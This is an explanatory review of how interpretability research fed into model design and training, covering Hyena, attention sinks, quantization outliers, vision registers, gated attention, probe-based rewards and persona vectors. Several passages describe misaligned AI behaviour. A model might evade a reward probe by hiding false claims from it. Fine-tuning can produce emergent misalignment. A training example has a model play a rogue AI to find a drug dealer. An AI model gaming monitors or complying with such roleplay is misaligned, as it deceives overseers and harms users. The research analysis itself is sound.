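Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) removed attention altogether in *Hyena Hierarchy*, two months after H3. They guided the design with recall, induction and other small tasks, which they called "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and made these tasks harder by using longer sequences and larger vocabularies. From the results they identified three properties of attention that a replacement should keep: it mixes information in a way that depends on the input, it can handle longer texts without many more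 parameters, and it lets every position use information from any earlier one.

Hyena alternates two inexpensive operations. The first, a long convolution, gives each position a weighted sum of the inputs up to that point, with weights that depend only on how far back each input is. The second, a gate, multiplies the result at each position by a number computed from the input there. If h_n is the set of weights in round n and x_n is the gate, one round is:

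z_{n+1} = x_n × (h_n ∗ z_n)

Here ∗ is convolution, and z_1 is the sequence of values. A small neural network generates the weights h_n, so they can cover the whole text without a separate parameter for every distance. With two rounds and a particular choice of weights, Hyena becomes H3.

On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena was right 97.2% of the time, while none of the other attention-free designs exceeded 3%. The gains on ordinary text were smaller. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2 on the Pile, about the same as a transformer's 9.1, and used 18% less computation in training, which Poli and colleagues describe as a 20% reduction. Their smallest models used almost as much computation as the transformers.

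Those figures look modest beside the theoretical advantage. For a text of N tokens, the work of attention grows as N², whereas a fast algorithm can compute a long convolution in work that grows as N log₂ N. At 8,192 tokens:

- N² = 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 units
- N log₂ N = 8,192 × 13 = 106,496 units

That is a factor of about 630. But the formulas leave out how much work a unit involves and how efficiently a chip performs it. In timed tests at this length, Hyena was five times as fast as standard attention but only twice as fast as FlashAttention, a version of attention written to make good use of graphics chips. At 4,096 tokens, FlashAttention was faster. Hyena's advantage reached a factor of 100 only at about 64,000 tokens.

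Total training compute falls by even less, because comparing positions is only part of a transformer's computation and Hyena still has to do most of the rest. The team measured its 20% reduction on texts of about 2,000 tokens, where the comparisons are a fairly small share of the total.

### A test that was too easy

By the end of 2023, it was clear that Hyena had not caught up with the transformer. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), including Michael Poli and Christopher Ré, who had worked on Hyena, trained 17 language models on the same data and found that attention still performed better. With about 360 million parameters and 10 billion tokens of training, Hyena had a perplexity of 10.07, compared with 9.44 for the transformer. In the Hyena team's own experiments, the two had been level at that stage. The newer comparison used a more modern transformer, so some of Hyena's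 earlier success may have come from being compared with a weaker one.

The researchers then looked at which predictions the models got wrong. They picked out tokens that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the passage but rare in the training data. These made up only 6.4% of all tokens, but on average they accounted for 82% of the performance gap between attention and the alternatives. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model twenty times its size.

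H3 and Hyena had nevertheless passed earlier recall tests almost perfectly, because the tests were too easy. Each sequence contained one question, always in the same place, and drew on a small vocabulary. Ordinary text requires many acts of recall at varying distances. For instance, after A 4 B 7 C 2, a model might be given C, then A, then B, and have to supply 2, 4 and 7. Arora and colleagues called this multi-query associative recall. They proved that gated-convolution models must get wider to solve it as the text gets longer, whereas attention models need not. A convolution gives the same weight to a given distance in every text, but the distance between a name and its repetition varies.

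They therefore let the mixing depend on the input. A hybrid that applied attention only where it was needed closed 97.4% of the gap while its compute still grew less than quadratically. The researchers reached their diagnosis by sorting errors and doing mathematical analysis, without having to examine a trained network's internal computations. Even so, they cited the Anthropic work as a reason to think recall matters for in-context learning.

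### From recall tests to hybrid models

The improved tests soon became part of a general method for choosing architectures. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) assembled a set of small tasks that a model can learn in minutes. Several are versions of recall, including one with irrelevant tokens mixed in and another whose keys and values span several tokens. A compression task is based on a separate interpretability finding that early attention layers often gather information from several tokens into one position for later layers to decode.

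To find out whether the tasks were informative, the researchers trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Designs that did well on the small tasks also tended to have lower perplexity for a given amount of training compute, especially among designs of the same type. The best designs were hybrids. For the same amount of compute, their perplexity was up to 20% lower than that of the strongest transformer, convolutional and recurrent models tested.

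Engineers can reuse these tests, which makes them a different kind of benefit from a single borrowed idea. They can reject an unpromising design after a few minutes of training and save the expensive runs for better candidates. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* had doubted that interpretability tools would speed up experiments much. Interpretability helped researchers choose these small tasks, which do speed up experiments, but the tasks themselves are ordinary performance tests that treat the network as a black box.

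People who cite the case disagree about how far its influence extends. Christopher Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, such as H3 and Based. *Interpretability externalities case study* said in 2023 that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring powerful AI much closer and that such architectures were unlikely to become the state of the art. The participant in that discussion who knew of no contribution to a state-of-the-art model thought that extra structure built into neural networks almost always loses to simpler methods with more computing power. The 2024 results count against that view, since the hybrids kept their advantage up to 7 billion parameters, though these were research models rather than products.

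A commercial model's hybrid architecture does not by itself show that interpretability research influenced its design. Together AI and Liquid AI had researchers on the 2024 team, so industry had access to the method. But any company whose customers submit long documents has a financial reason to replace some of its attention layers, whether or not its engineers know about induction heads. A technical report would be better evidence if the developers described choosing layers by their recall scores or gave the induction-head research as a reason for their design. A citation in a list of related work would be much weaker evidence.

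### Would it have happened anyway?

Fu and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's work had inspired their tests and that research of this kind had informed the design of H3. *Interpretability externalities case study* quotes the Hyena team as saying that their work would not have been possible without, among other things, research on the mechanisms of transformers. That is strong language, but researchers rarely discuss in their acknowledgements whether they would have had the same idea anyway.

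Most of the ideas behind these models were older than the induction-heads paper. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to work on memory in 1969 and 1982, and to neural-network papers from 2014 and 2016. The H3 team took its version of the task from the 2016 paper. Many researchers were already looking for more efficient forms of attention, and had proposed a series of approximations from 2019 onwards. Harsh Mehta and colleagues, who designed Gated State Spaces, had also combined state space layers with attention before H3.

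Fu and colleagues trained a version of Mehta's hybrid alongside their own, so comparing the two gives a rough estimate of what the recall tests added. All the models had 12 layers and about 125 million parameters.

| Model | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer, for comparison | – | 20.6 (all layers use attention) |

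Without attention, replacing Gated State Spaces with H3 lowered perplexity by 3.0 points, which closed most of the gap with the transformer. In the hybrids, the same replacement lowered it by only 0.2. The H3 hybrid beat the transformer by 1.0 point, but the Gated State Spaces hybrid already beat it by 0.8, even though Gated State Spaces had done badly on both recall tests. Presumably two attention layers can handle most of the recall by themselves, leaving little for a better state space layer to add. These numbers come from a single model size and dataset, so the 0.2 might be partly chance.

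Interpretability therefore deserves considerable credit for H3 as a replacement for attention, but much less for the first hybrids outperforming transformers. It may deserve more for later hybrids, since the 2024 team used recall tests to choose among them. It is unclear how much more, because nobody ran the same search with tests that were not influenced by interpretability.

The Anthropic paper gave designers a reason to take an old task seriously. Most toy problems reveal little about language, but Olsson and colleagues argued that one simple operation might underlie most in-context learning, which gave the H3 team grounds for building a layer around it. The paper also showed how two attention heads carry out the operation, and H3 reproduces one step of it with its delayed key.

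Researchers could probably have found the weakness without the interpretability work. The error analysis in *Zoology* needed only trained models and a rule for spotting repeated pairs, and it traced the weakness to recall. It appeared a year after H3, so the lasting effect of the interpretability work on capabilities may have been to bring some designs forward by about a year. That estimate could be too low, because two years of work on induction heads and the models they inspired had already taught researchers to look at recall.

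## Attention sinks, outlier activations and cheaper or better models

Between 2022 and 2025, several teams looked inside transformers to find out why they broke down in long conversations, lost accuracy when compressed, or produced speckled maps of images. Much of what they found involved one quirk of attention. H3 and Hyena were research models, but OpenAI and Alibaba have since released models whose attention layers address this quirk.

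### Why attention collects on the first token

An attention head gives every token it can see a score, then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax. If x_i is the score of token i, its weight is:

weight_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + … + e^(x_n))

A head's attention weights always sum to 1, even when none of the tokens are relevant to it. Suppose a head copies names, and none of the four tokens it can attend to is a name. If all four score 0, each gets a weight of 0.25, and the head adds the average of four irrelevant values to the model's computation.

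A head can avoid this by giving one token a high score regardless of the text. If the first token scores 5 and the other three score 0, the first gets a weight of 148.4 / 151.4 = 0.98, and the others get 0.0066 each. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks. They think models use the first few tokens as sinks because nearly all later tokens can attend to them.

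Sinks may be useful to a model. In work that followed StreamingLLM, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 80% of the attention heads of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B. They argue that sinks keep a deep network from blending its tokens together until it can't distinguish them. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, written by StreamingLLM's first author, describes this work.

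### Long conversations

A language model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a long conversation the cache takes up too much memory, and an obvious fix is to keep only the most recent tokens. When Xiao and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-13B with a cache of 1,024 tokens, the model's perplexity on a long book was 5,158, which means it was producing nonsense. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

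In the four-token example, removing the first token raises the weight of each of the other three from 0.0066 to 0.33, about fifty times as much, so a head that was adding almost nothing now adds noise. The meaning of the first tokens hardly matters, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when the researchers replaced them with line breaks.

StreamingLLM never discards those first tokens. It kept several families of models stable over 4 million tokens and generated each token up to 22.2 times as fast as the only alternative of acceptable quality, which recomputes the recent text for each new token. But the model still can't use anything that has dropped out of the cache.

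Xiao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text. That model needed only that one sink token for streaming, but it did about as well as an ordinary model on standard benchmarks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) similarly found that designs that move the sink from the first token to a learned bias perform about the same. A better sink therefore doesn't automatically make a model more capable, but it helps when the old sink interferes with something else, such as using a small cache.

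According to MIT HAN Lab, Intel added StreamingLLM to its software for running language models in October 2023, a month after the paper appeared, and Hugging Face and NVIDIA had done the same by January 2024.

In August 2025, OpenAI put a related change into the architecture of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the denominator of each head's softmax. If b is the bias, the weight becomes:

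weight_i = e^(x_i) / (e^b + e^(x_1) + … + e^(x_n))

With b = 5 and three irrelevant tokens that score 0, each token gets 0.0066 and the remaining 0.98 goes to no token. The card describes the bias as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", which is weaker than MIT HAN Lab's claim that the card explicitly attributes this design to StreamingLLM. Evan Miller proposed off-by-one attention, which adds 1 to the denominator, in 2023. The card's description of the architecture doesn't include any measurement of what the bias contributes.

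The bias doesn't remove sinks completely. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found them on the first token in the smaller gpt-oss model. It suggests this is because OpenAI's bias has no value vector, so the model still needs a real token to add a constant to a head's output. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with a learned term in the denominator.

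### Outliers and low-precision arithmetic

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by quantizing it, or storing its numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory needed. The simplest method multiplies every number in a group by 127 / m, where m is the largest absolute value in the group, and rounds the result to a whole number between −127 and 127. The computer later divides by the same factor to approximately recover the originals.

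This works badly when one number is much larger than the rest. The table shows what the method recovers from three ordinary activations, first alone and then alongside an activation of 60.

| Original value | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered without the 60 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 3.00 | – |
| Recovered with the 60 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 2.83 | 60 |

The steps between representable numbers have become twenty times as wide, and the smallest activation has vanished.

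In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found activations like this in every layer of transformers with about 6.7 billion parameters or more. These outliers were up to 20 times as large as other activations, and in models of that size they were concentrated in six dimensions. Engineers couldn't simply delete them, because setting those dimensions to zero increased perplexity by 600–1,000%, whereas removing the same number of random dimensions increased it by about 0.1%.

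Dettmers and colleagues therefore kept the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and quantized the other 99.9% to 8 bits. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the simple method raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while theirs left it at 12.45. Their method also almost halved the memory needed by BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, so people could run models of that size on a single server with consumer graphics cards.

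That method works around outliers without explaining them. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, looked for the cause. They examined BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that over 97% of the outliers in its later layers occurred at punctuation marks and separator tokens. A head they examined put most of its attention on the same tokens, which had small values. In other words, these tokens were sinks. The researchers proposed the following explanation:

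1. A head that should leave a token unchanged needs near-zero weights on everything except the sink.
2. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the sink's score further above the others.
3. A normalization step shrinks large activations before they reach the attention layer. To keep the scores far enough apart, the preceding feed-forward network has to produce enormous ones.

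If this is right, a head that could produce exact zeros wouldn't need outliers. The researchers stretched the weights slightly and cut off whatever fell outside the range from 0 to 1. In their best setting:

new weight = clip(1.03 × weight − 0.03, 0, 1)

An attention weight of 0.0066 becomes exactly 0, so training no longer enlarges activations to bring it closer to 0. BERT's largest activations fell from 735 to 20. With 8-bit weights and activations, its average perplexity fell from 1,294 to 4.55, though the first figure varied enormously between training runs. Without quantization, perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41. Of all the work on sinks and outliers, this is the clearest case of an explanation leading to an improvement, though this BERT had only 109 million parameters.

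*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar link between very large activations and concentrated attention in GPT-2. When GPT-2 had extra learned keys and values, most of the attention moved to them.

MIT HAN Lab speculates that the bias in gpt-oss helped OpenAI store most of the models' weights in about 4 bits each, which lets the larger model fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip. OpenAI doesn't make that connection. Any benefit would be indirect, because OpenAI quantized weights, whereas sinks are linked to outliers in activations.

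### Registers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why DINOv2, an image model from Meta, was excellent at most tasks but did poorly with LOST, a method that uses a model's internal maps to find objects without labels. DINOv2's maps contained bright specks in plain areas of background. About 2.4% of patches had activation vectors roughly ten times as long as normal.

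Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary and outlier patches. The probes predicted a patch's position in the image with 41.7% accuracy for ordinary patches and 22.8% for outliers. When identifying the type of aircraft in a photograph from a single patch, they reached 17.1% accuracy with ordinary patches and 79.1% with outliers. So the outliers held less local information and more information about the whole image. The researchers concluded that the model detects patches with little useful content and reuses them for internal computation.

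They gave the model a few extra tokens, called registers, to use as working space. Registers correspond to no part of the image, and the model discards them at the end. The outliers disappeared. Scores for object discovery on one standard dataset rose from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III, another vision model, but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 for a third, OpenCLIP. Gains on other tasks were small. DINOv2's accuracy at classifying images, for instance, rose from 84.3% to 84.8%.

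Language researchers had already tried the extra tokens in 2020 to improve translation, and the probes gave a reason to use them for images. Later designs have adopted them, including *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer with four registers by default.

### Gated attention

Bondarenko and colleagues had also tried adding a gate to each head, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. A head with nothing to add can close its gate instead of using a sink. Two years later, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates on much larger models, mostly within Alibaba's Qwen team. If y is the head's output and x the layer's input at the current position, then:

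gated output = y × sigmoid(xW)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training determines W. In the version that worked best, every component of y has its own gate.

In a 15-billion-parameter model, this gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8, while slowing the model by less than 2%. Using the same number of extra parameters for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Gates also made training more stable. A smaller model without them failed to train at a high learning rate, while the gated version trained well at the same rate.

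The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Results from other variants the team trained suggest that removing this sink explains at most part of the model's improvement.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Gate on each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| The same gate, unable to go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% |
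| Gate on the values instead | 5.820 | 29.7% |

A gate that can't close leaves the sink almost unchanged but achieves nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. Rescaling each head's output without a gate achieves about two thirds. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to non-linearity. Standard attention applies two matrix multiplications in a row, which are equivalent to a single, rather restricted one, and a gate or rescaling step between them lets the layer compute more. The gate on the values also cut the largest activations by almost 90% while much of the sink remained, so a model can have sinks without extreme outliers.

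Removing the sink may matter more for long texts. The models with and without gates scored about the same on a long-text benchmark up to 32,000 tokens. After the team extended both models' context windows to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. The researchers suspect that the extension disrupts the sinks that ordinary models rely on, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation.

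The team was comparing places to put gates, not trying to remove sinks. It noticed the effect on sinks while working out why the best position worked.

NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper one of its best paper awards, and the award committee expects developers to adopt the idea widely. According to the paper's final abstract, Qwen3-Next uses the gate. Alibaba Cloud confirms this and says the model combines gated attention with Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention that needs less compute, so we can't tell from the model's performance how much the gate contributed.

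### Does this count as mechanistic interpretability?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts cites research on outliers, attention sinks and registers as evidence that interpretability has improved models. He allows that some of this research consists of "free-form, ad hoc analyses" but still counts it as interpretability, and he argues that anyone who excludes the improvement itself from interpretability has defined the field too narrowly.

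Potts has a good case for counting improvements as results of interpretability. The clipped softmax followed from an explanation of outliers, and it would be odd to credit interpretability with the explanation but not the fix. Counting every free-form analysis as interpretability is harder to defend. Potts also writes that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. If all such analysis is interpretability, then interpretability contributed to every major innovation in AI, and the claim that it advances capabilities is true by definition.

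Explaining a network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations is a narrower activity, and only some of this work does it. Bondarenko and colleagues traced outliers through three parts of the network and tested their explanation by changing one of those parts. Xiao and colleagues gave a simpler explanation of why the cache fails, which also qualifies. Darcet and colleagues are a borderline case because they showed what the odd patches contain but not which computations put it there. Dettmers and colleagues mainly described where outliers occur and how much they matter. Qiu and colleagues explained their gate's effects, but only after finding that it worked.

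Some people might count only work that identifies specific features or circuits as mechanistic interpretability. That definition would exclude all five papers, but later work on the same phenomena fits it better. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies "register neurons" and moves their activations into an extra token, which gives an existing model a register without retraining. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that removing one learned term, the bias in the queries, drastically weakens GPT-2's sinks. NVIDIA had added StreamingLLM to its software two years earlier.

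On the broad definition, interpretability has a substantial record of making models cheaper or better. On the strictest one, only cases like induction heads and the register neurons count, so the claim that interpretability mostly advances capabilities rests on very few examples. The same definition should apply to safety. Potts, who sees little contribution to safety so far, says that free-form analysis found the causes of extreme flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but doesn't count this as a success for interpretability. It probably should count under the broad definition, which includes sinks and outliers. Anyone who uses the broad definition for capabilities and the strict one for safety is likely to conclude that interpretability mostly advances capabilities, almost regardless of the evidence.

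### Who did the work, and why

All five teams had practical aims. Dettmers and colleagues, at the University of Washington, Meta and Hugging Face, wanted to let people run large models on cheaper hardware. Bondarenko and colleagues work for Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, where memory and power are scarce. StreamingLLM's first author describes it as "a practical engineering problem" from an internship at Meta. Darcet and colleagues, at Meta and the French institute Inria, wanted to know why a good image model did badly with an object-finding method. The Qwen team wanted to know which gates improve language models.

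These improvements owed something to earlier interpretability research, but little to research done for safety. Bondarenko and colleagues cite academic studies of BERT, including one from 2019 that had suggested heads attend to separator tokens when their usual function doesn't apply. Qiu and colleagues cite the induction-heads paper only in passing, as one of several showing that different heads do different things. These cases are good evidence that understanding a network's internals can help people improve it, but not that safety-motivated interpretability caused the improvements.

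Capabilities teams evidently do this kind of analysis themselves when they have a problem to solve. In 2023 alone, Bondarenko and colleagues, Miller, Xiao and colleagues, and Darcet and colleagues all published related ideas, so a similar paper from a safety researcher would probably have sped up progress by months at most. But Intel adopted StreamingLLM quickly, which suggests that an insight nobody else was close to would spread just as fast if it saved money.

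*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, a runner-up for the same NeurIPS award, is more directly connected to a lab that does interpretability with safety in mind. According to NeurIPS's summary, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore used Anthropic's toy model of superposition to study why larger language models make smaller errors. They found that when superposition is strong, a model's error falls in inverse proportion to the width of its vectors. So far this explains a trend that developers were already exploiting, but the researchers hope it will also help show when that trend can be improved.

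## Using interpretability during training

Registers and the clipped softmax are design changes that came from studying the inside of a network. Developers can also use a model's internals directly in training. They can reward the model according to a probe's output, delete a concept from its activations while it learns, steer it during training so that it doesn't acquire an unwanted trait, or select training examples by the features they would strengthen. None of this requires turning an explanation into a better architecture, so interpretability could become useful to nearly every developer. The same methods could also undermine the tools that safety researchers hope to use as an independent check.

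### Rewarding a model with a probe

Goodfire's hallucination experiment, which reduced false claims by 58%, is the most detailed example of a probe reward. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in Gemma's answers, and another graded its attempts to retract or correct them. Prasad and colleagues trained both sets to imitate the judgements of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, using about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

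Retractions and corrections each had their own reward probe. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a response was the matching probe's score multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma model generated from the text. The team also steered the mix towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions, because retractions are easier to learn.

During reinforcement learning, the version of Gemma being trained writes a response, a frozen copy of the original model reads it, and the probe scores the frozen copy's activations. If the probe scored the trained model's own activations, the model could get a higher reward by representing false claims in a way the probe misses, without changing its answer. Because the probe scores the frozen copy, the model can change its score only by changing what it writes. It might still find wording that keeps the probe from detecting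 false claims, but Gemini's grades improved during training, which suggests that this mostly didn't happen.

After training, the team ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. The probes identified good responses about as well as they had using the frozen copy's activations, though this comparison used a single random seed.

Much of the 58% reduction came from steps other than training. Hallucinations fell by roughly 31% when the probes monitored the untrained Gemma and the pipeline inserted corrections as Gemma wrote. The full result also relied on Gemma drafting 32 responses to each doubtful claim and the probes selecting one. In a test with 256 drafts from the untrained model, the probes' selections succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than selections based on Gemma's own 1-to-10 scores. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about its accuracy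 that it doesn't use when asked directly.

The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not improve by saying less. Gemini picked its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. In use, the monitoring probes caught 56% of false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false.

In a shorter account on the company's website, Prasad and colleagues say the whole training run cost about $2,500, less than the $3,818 they report in their paper for computing rewards alone.

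Goodfire made all these measurements itself, on one model. Others are trying related ideas. For example, *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* describes rewarding a model at every token according to its sparse autoencoder features. This reward differs from Goodfire's, so the paper doesn't test Goodfire's result.

### Deleting a concept, or adding it

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, can change the model's behavior far beyond what those examples cover. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start suggesting self-harm in reply to everyday questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

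Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes a concept from the activations while the model trains. If v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, each activation vector x becomes:

x − (x·v)v

The dot product x·v measures how far x points in the concept's direction, and subtracting that much of v from x removes the concept. The model then has to fit the examples without it. Neel Nanda, who worked on the method and leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says it works to some extent. He reasons that training finds the easiest way to fit the data. A model can fit examples of insecure code by becoming malicious in general, or just by learning to write insecure code. If researchers delete general malice, learning only to write insecure code may be easier than learning a new representation of malice. He thinks the deletion has to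 be much more robust when the model has no such alternative way to fit the data.

Anthropic's persona vectors work the other way round, by adding the unwanted trait during training. To find the vector for "evil", researchers have a model answer the same questions under a prompt that asks it to be evil and one that asks it to be helpful. They subtract the average activations under the helpful prompt from the average under the evil one. During fine-tuning, they add a multiple of this vector to the model's activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data. If fitting the data takes a shift of 5 towards evil and the vector supplies 5, the weights don't have to change to produce that shift. When the researchers remove the vector after training, they remove the trait too.

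Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this independently in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, then measured how often it gave harmful answers to general questions and to questions on the subject of the training data.

| Training data | General questions, no safeguard | General questions, persona vector | Same subject, no safeguard | Same subject, persona vector |
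|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

On general questions, the vector reduced harmful answers by an average of 96.6%. The researchers count the drop on the trained subject as a drawback, because they want a safeguard that stops bad behaviour from spreading but still lets the model learn its training data. Each figure comes from a single run.

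The effect on useful skills depended on the type of training. In ordinary fine-tuning, the vector did not consistently hurt the learning of arithmetic with swapped operators, and it raised accuracy on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 48.8%. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without the vector, but ended at 66.0% with a weak evil vector and 38.3% with a strong one. This is presumably because ordinary fine-tuning supplies the answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own while the vector distorts its reasoning.

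Kaczér and colleagues got almost the same protection without using the model's internals. They mixed 5% harmless examples into the training data, choosing ones that were much less predictable to deliberately misaligned models than to an aligned model. Harmful answers to general questions fell by 94.3%, and the model still learned its narrow task. In the mathematics test, accuracy was 91.3% with harmless examples mixed in. They recommend this method over persona vectors, so steering during training does improve safety, but another method can replace it, at least for this problem.

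### Predicting what data will teach

Developers often finish training a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred answers may be more accurate, but they may also contain more bold type or more flattery, and the model can learn all of it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire paper, describe the ideal result of this training with a standard formula:

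new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reward and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and equally likely before training, but one uses bold type, which earns it an extra reward of 1. With β = 1, training makes that answer e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other. A developer can cancel this effect by replacing r with r − λs, where s is a probe's or feature's score for bold type and λ sets the strength of the correction. If λs is 1 for the bold answer and 0 for the plain one, the two stay equally likely.

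To use this, developers need to know what to correct. Bhalla and colleagues studied Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 pairs of answers in which one answer is marked as preferred. They ran both answers in each pair through a sparse autoencoder, then grouped features that tend to occur together and, separately, pairs whose answers dealt with similar things. Within each group of pairs, they checked whether a set of features appeared more often in the preferred answers, compared with the rest of the collection. This comparison removes general effects, such as preferred answers being longer. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data, predictions based on this method accounted for 90% of the variation in how the model's features changed. A related method for behaviours tied to particular prompts accounted for 58%.

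Dolci taught models to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives the example of a prompt that casts the model as a rogue AI in a fictional world and asks it to find a dealer in illegal substances. The preferred answer plays along, while the rejected one refuses. Subtracting the relevant score from the reward, or adding it where the developers wanted more of a behaviour, worked best across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models refused more harmful requests and kept much of the accuracy they had gained from the data.

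Goodfire presents this as an improvement in both safety and performance, but it is comparing against the model before it was trained on Dolci. Ordinary training on Dolci improves performance by a similar amount, so what interpretability added was preventing the loss of safety that came with it. That is still useful to a developer who would otherwise have had to give up some of the performance gain.

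On average, the best correction method reduced each of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including flattery in answers to nonsensical physics questions, but only the reduction in invented web links was statistically reliable. Researchers can also reverse the correction to strengthen a trait, including one unrelated to safety. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, made a model markedly more playful with a small loss of accuracy.

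Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a simpler version for OLMo 2 7B. Removing the examples that a probe flagged and then retraining made the model less willing to help with harmful requests. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), at Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, also try to predict unintended behaviour before training. They average a model's representations of the candidate data, add the average to the untrained model's activations, and look for biases and unsafe answers.

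### The promise of intentional design

Goodfire calls its broader plan intentional design. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, compares ordinary training, in which developers train a model, test it, change the data and try again, with selective breeding. He hopes to replace this with something closer to genetic engineering, in which developers choose what the model learns from each example.

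His illustration is a model that practises mathematics on text written in pirate slang. For each example, training computes a gradient, which determines how the weights should change. McGrath estimates how much the example would affect each sparse autoencoder feature f:

effect on f = average over tokens of a × (d·g)

Here a is the feature's activation, d is its direction, and g is the gradient at that token. The resulting list includes mathematics, pirate speech, and incidental features such as sentences that begin with "So". A user could then tell the developer "stop talking like a pirate", and an algorithm would remove pirate speech from what the model learns and keep the mathematics. McGrath imagines a language model following a written constitution to make these choices for every example.

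He expects this to let a model learn the same thing from fewer examples. A label marking the better of two answers carries at most one bit of information. If the answers could differ in 1,000 ways, identifying the difference the user dislikes takes about log₂ 1,000, or 10 bits, so even perfectly chosen comparisons would require about ten labels. A single sentence can describe that difference, provided the developer can connect the words to the right part of the network.

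If that works, it would be a large capability gain, because the model would need fewer examples to learn almost any skill. McGrath expects "a dramatically better return to scale", but his essay reports no measurement of sample efficiency. The hallucination experiment made each reward cheaper but didn't test whether the model needed fewer of them. McGrath argues that the approach could also help alignment, because developers could stop a model from learning things they never meant to teach it, as happens in emergent misalignment. He also thinks interpretability researchers could use the success or failure of training as a practical measure of their progress.

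McGrath acknowledges that the obvious method, deleting the pirate direction from the gradient, fails because training eventually finds another way to represent pirate speech. His principle is therefore to avoid fighting gradient descent, the process that adjusts the weights, and he says that Goodfire has found ways to change the gradient that training hasn't yet circumvented. One critic of the essay doubted that this would last. Researchers can't interpret every component of a gradient, so the pressure to learn an unwanted lesson may move into the components they don't understand.

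Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, so it has a commercial interest in this research. It published the essay on 5 February 2026, the day it announced its latest funding round. The company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

### Would training spoil the check?

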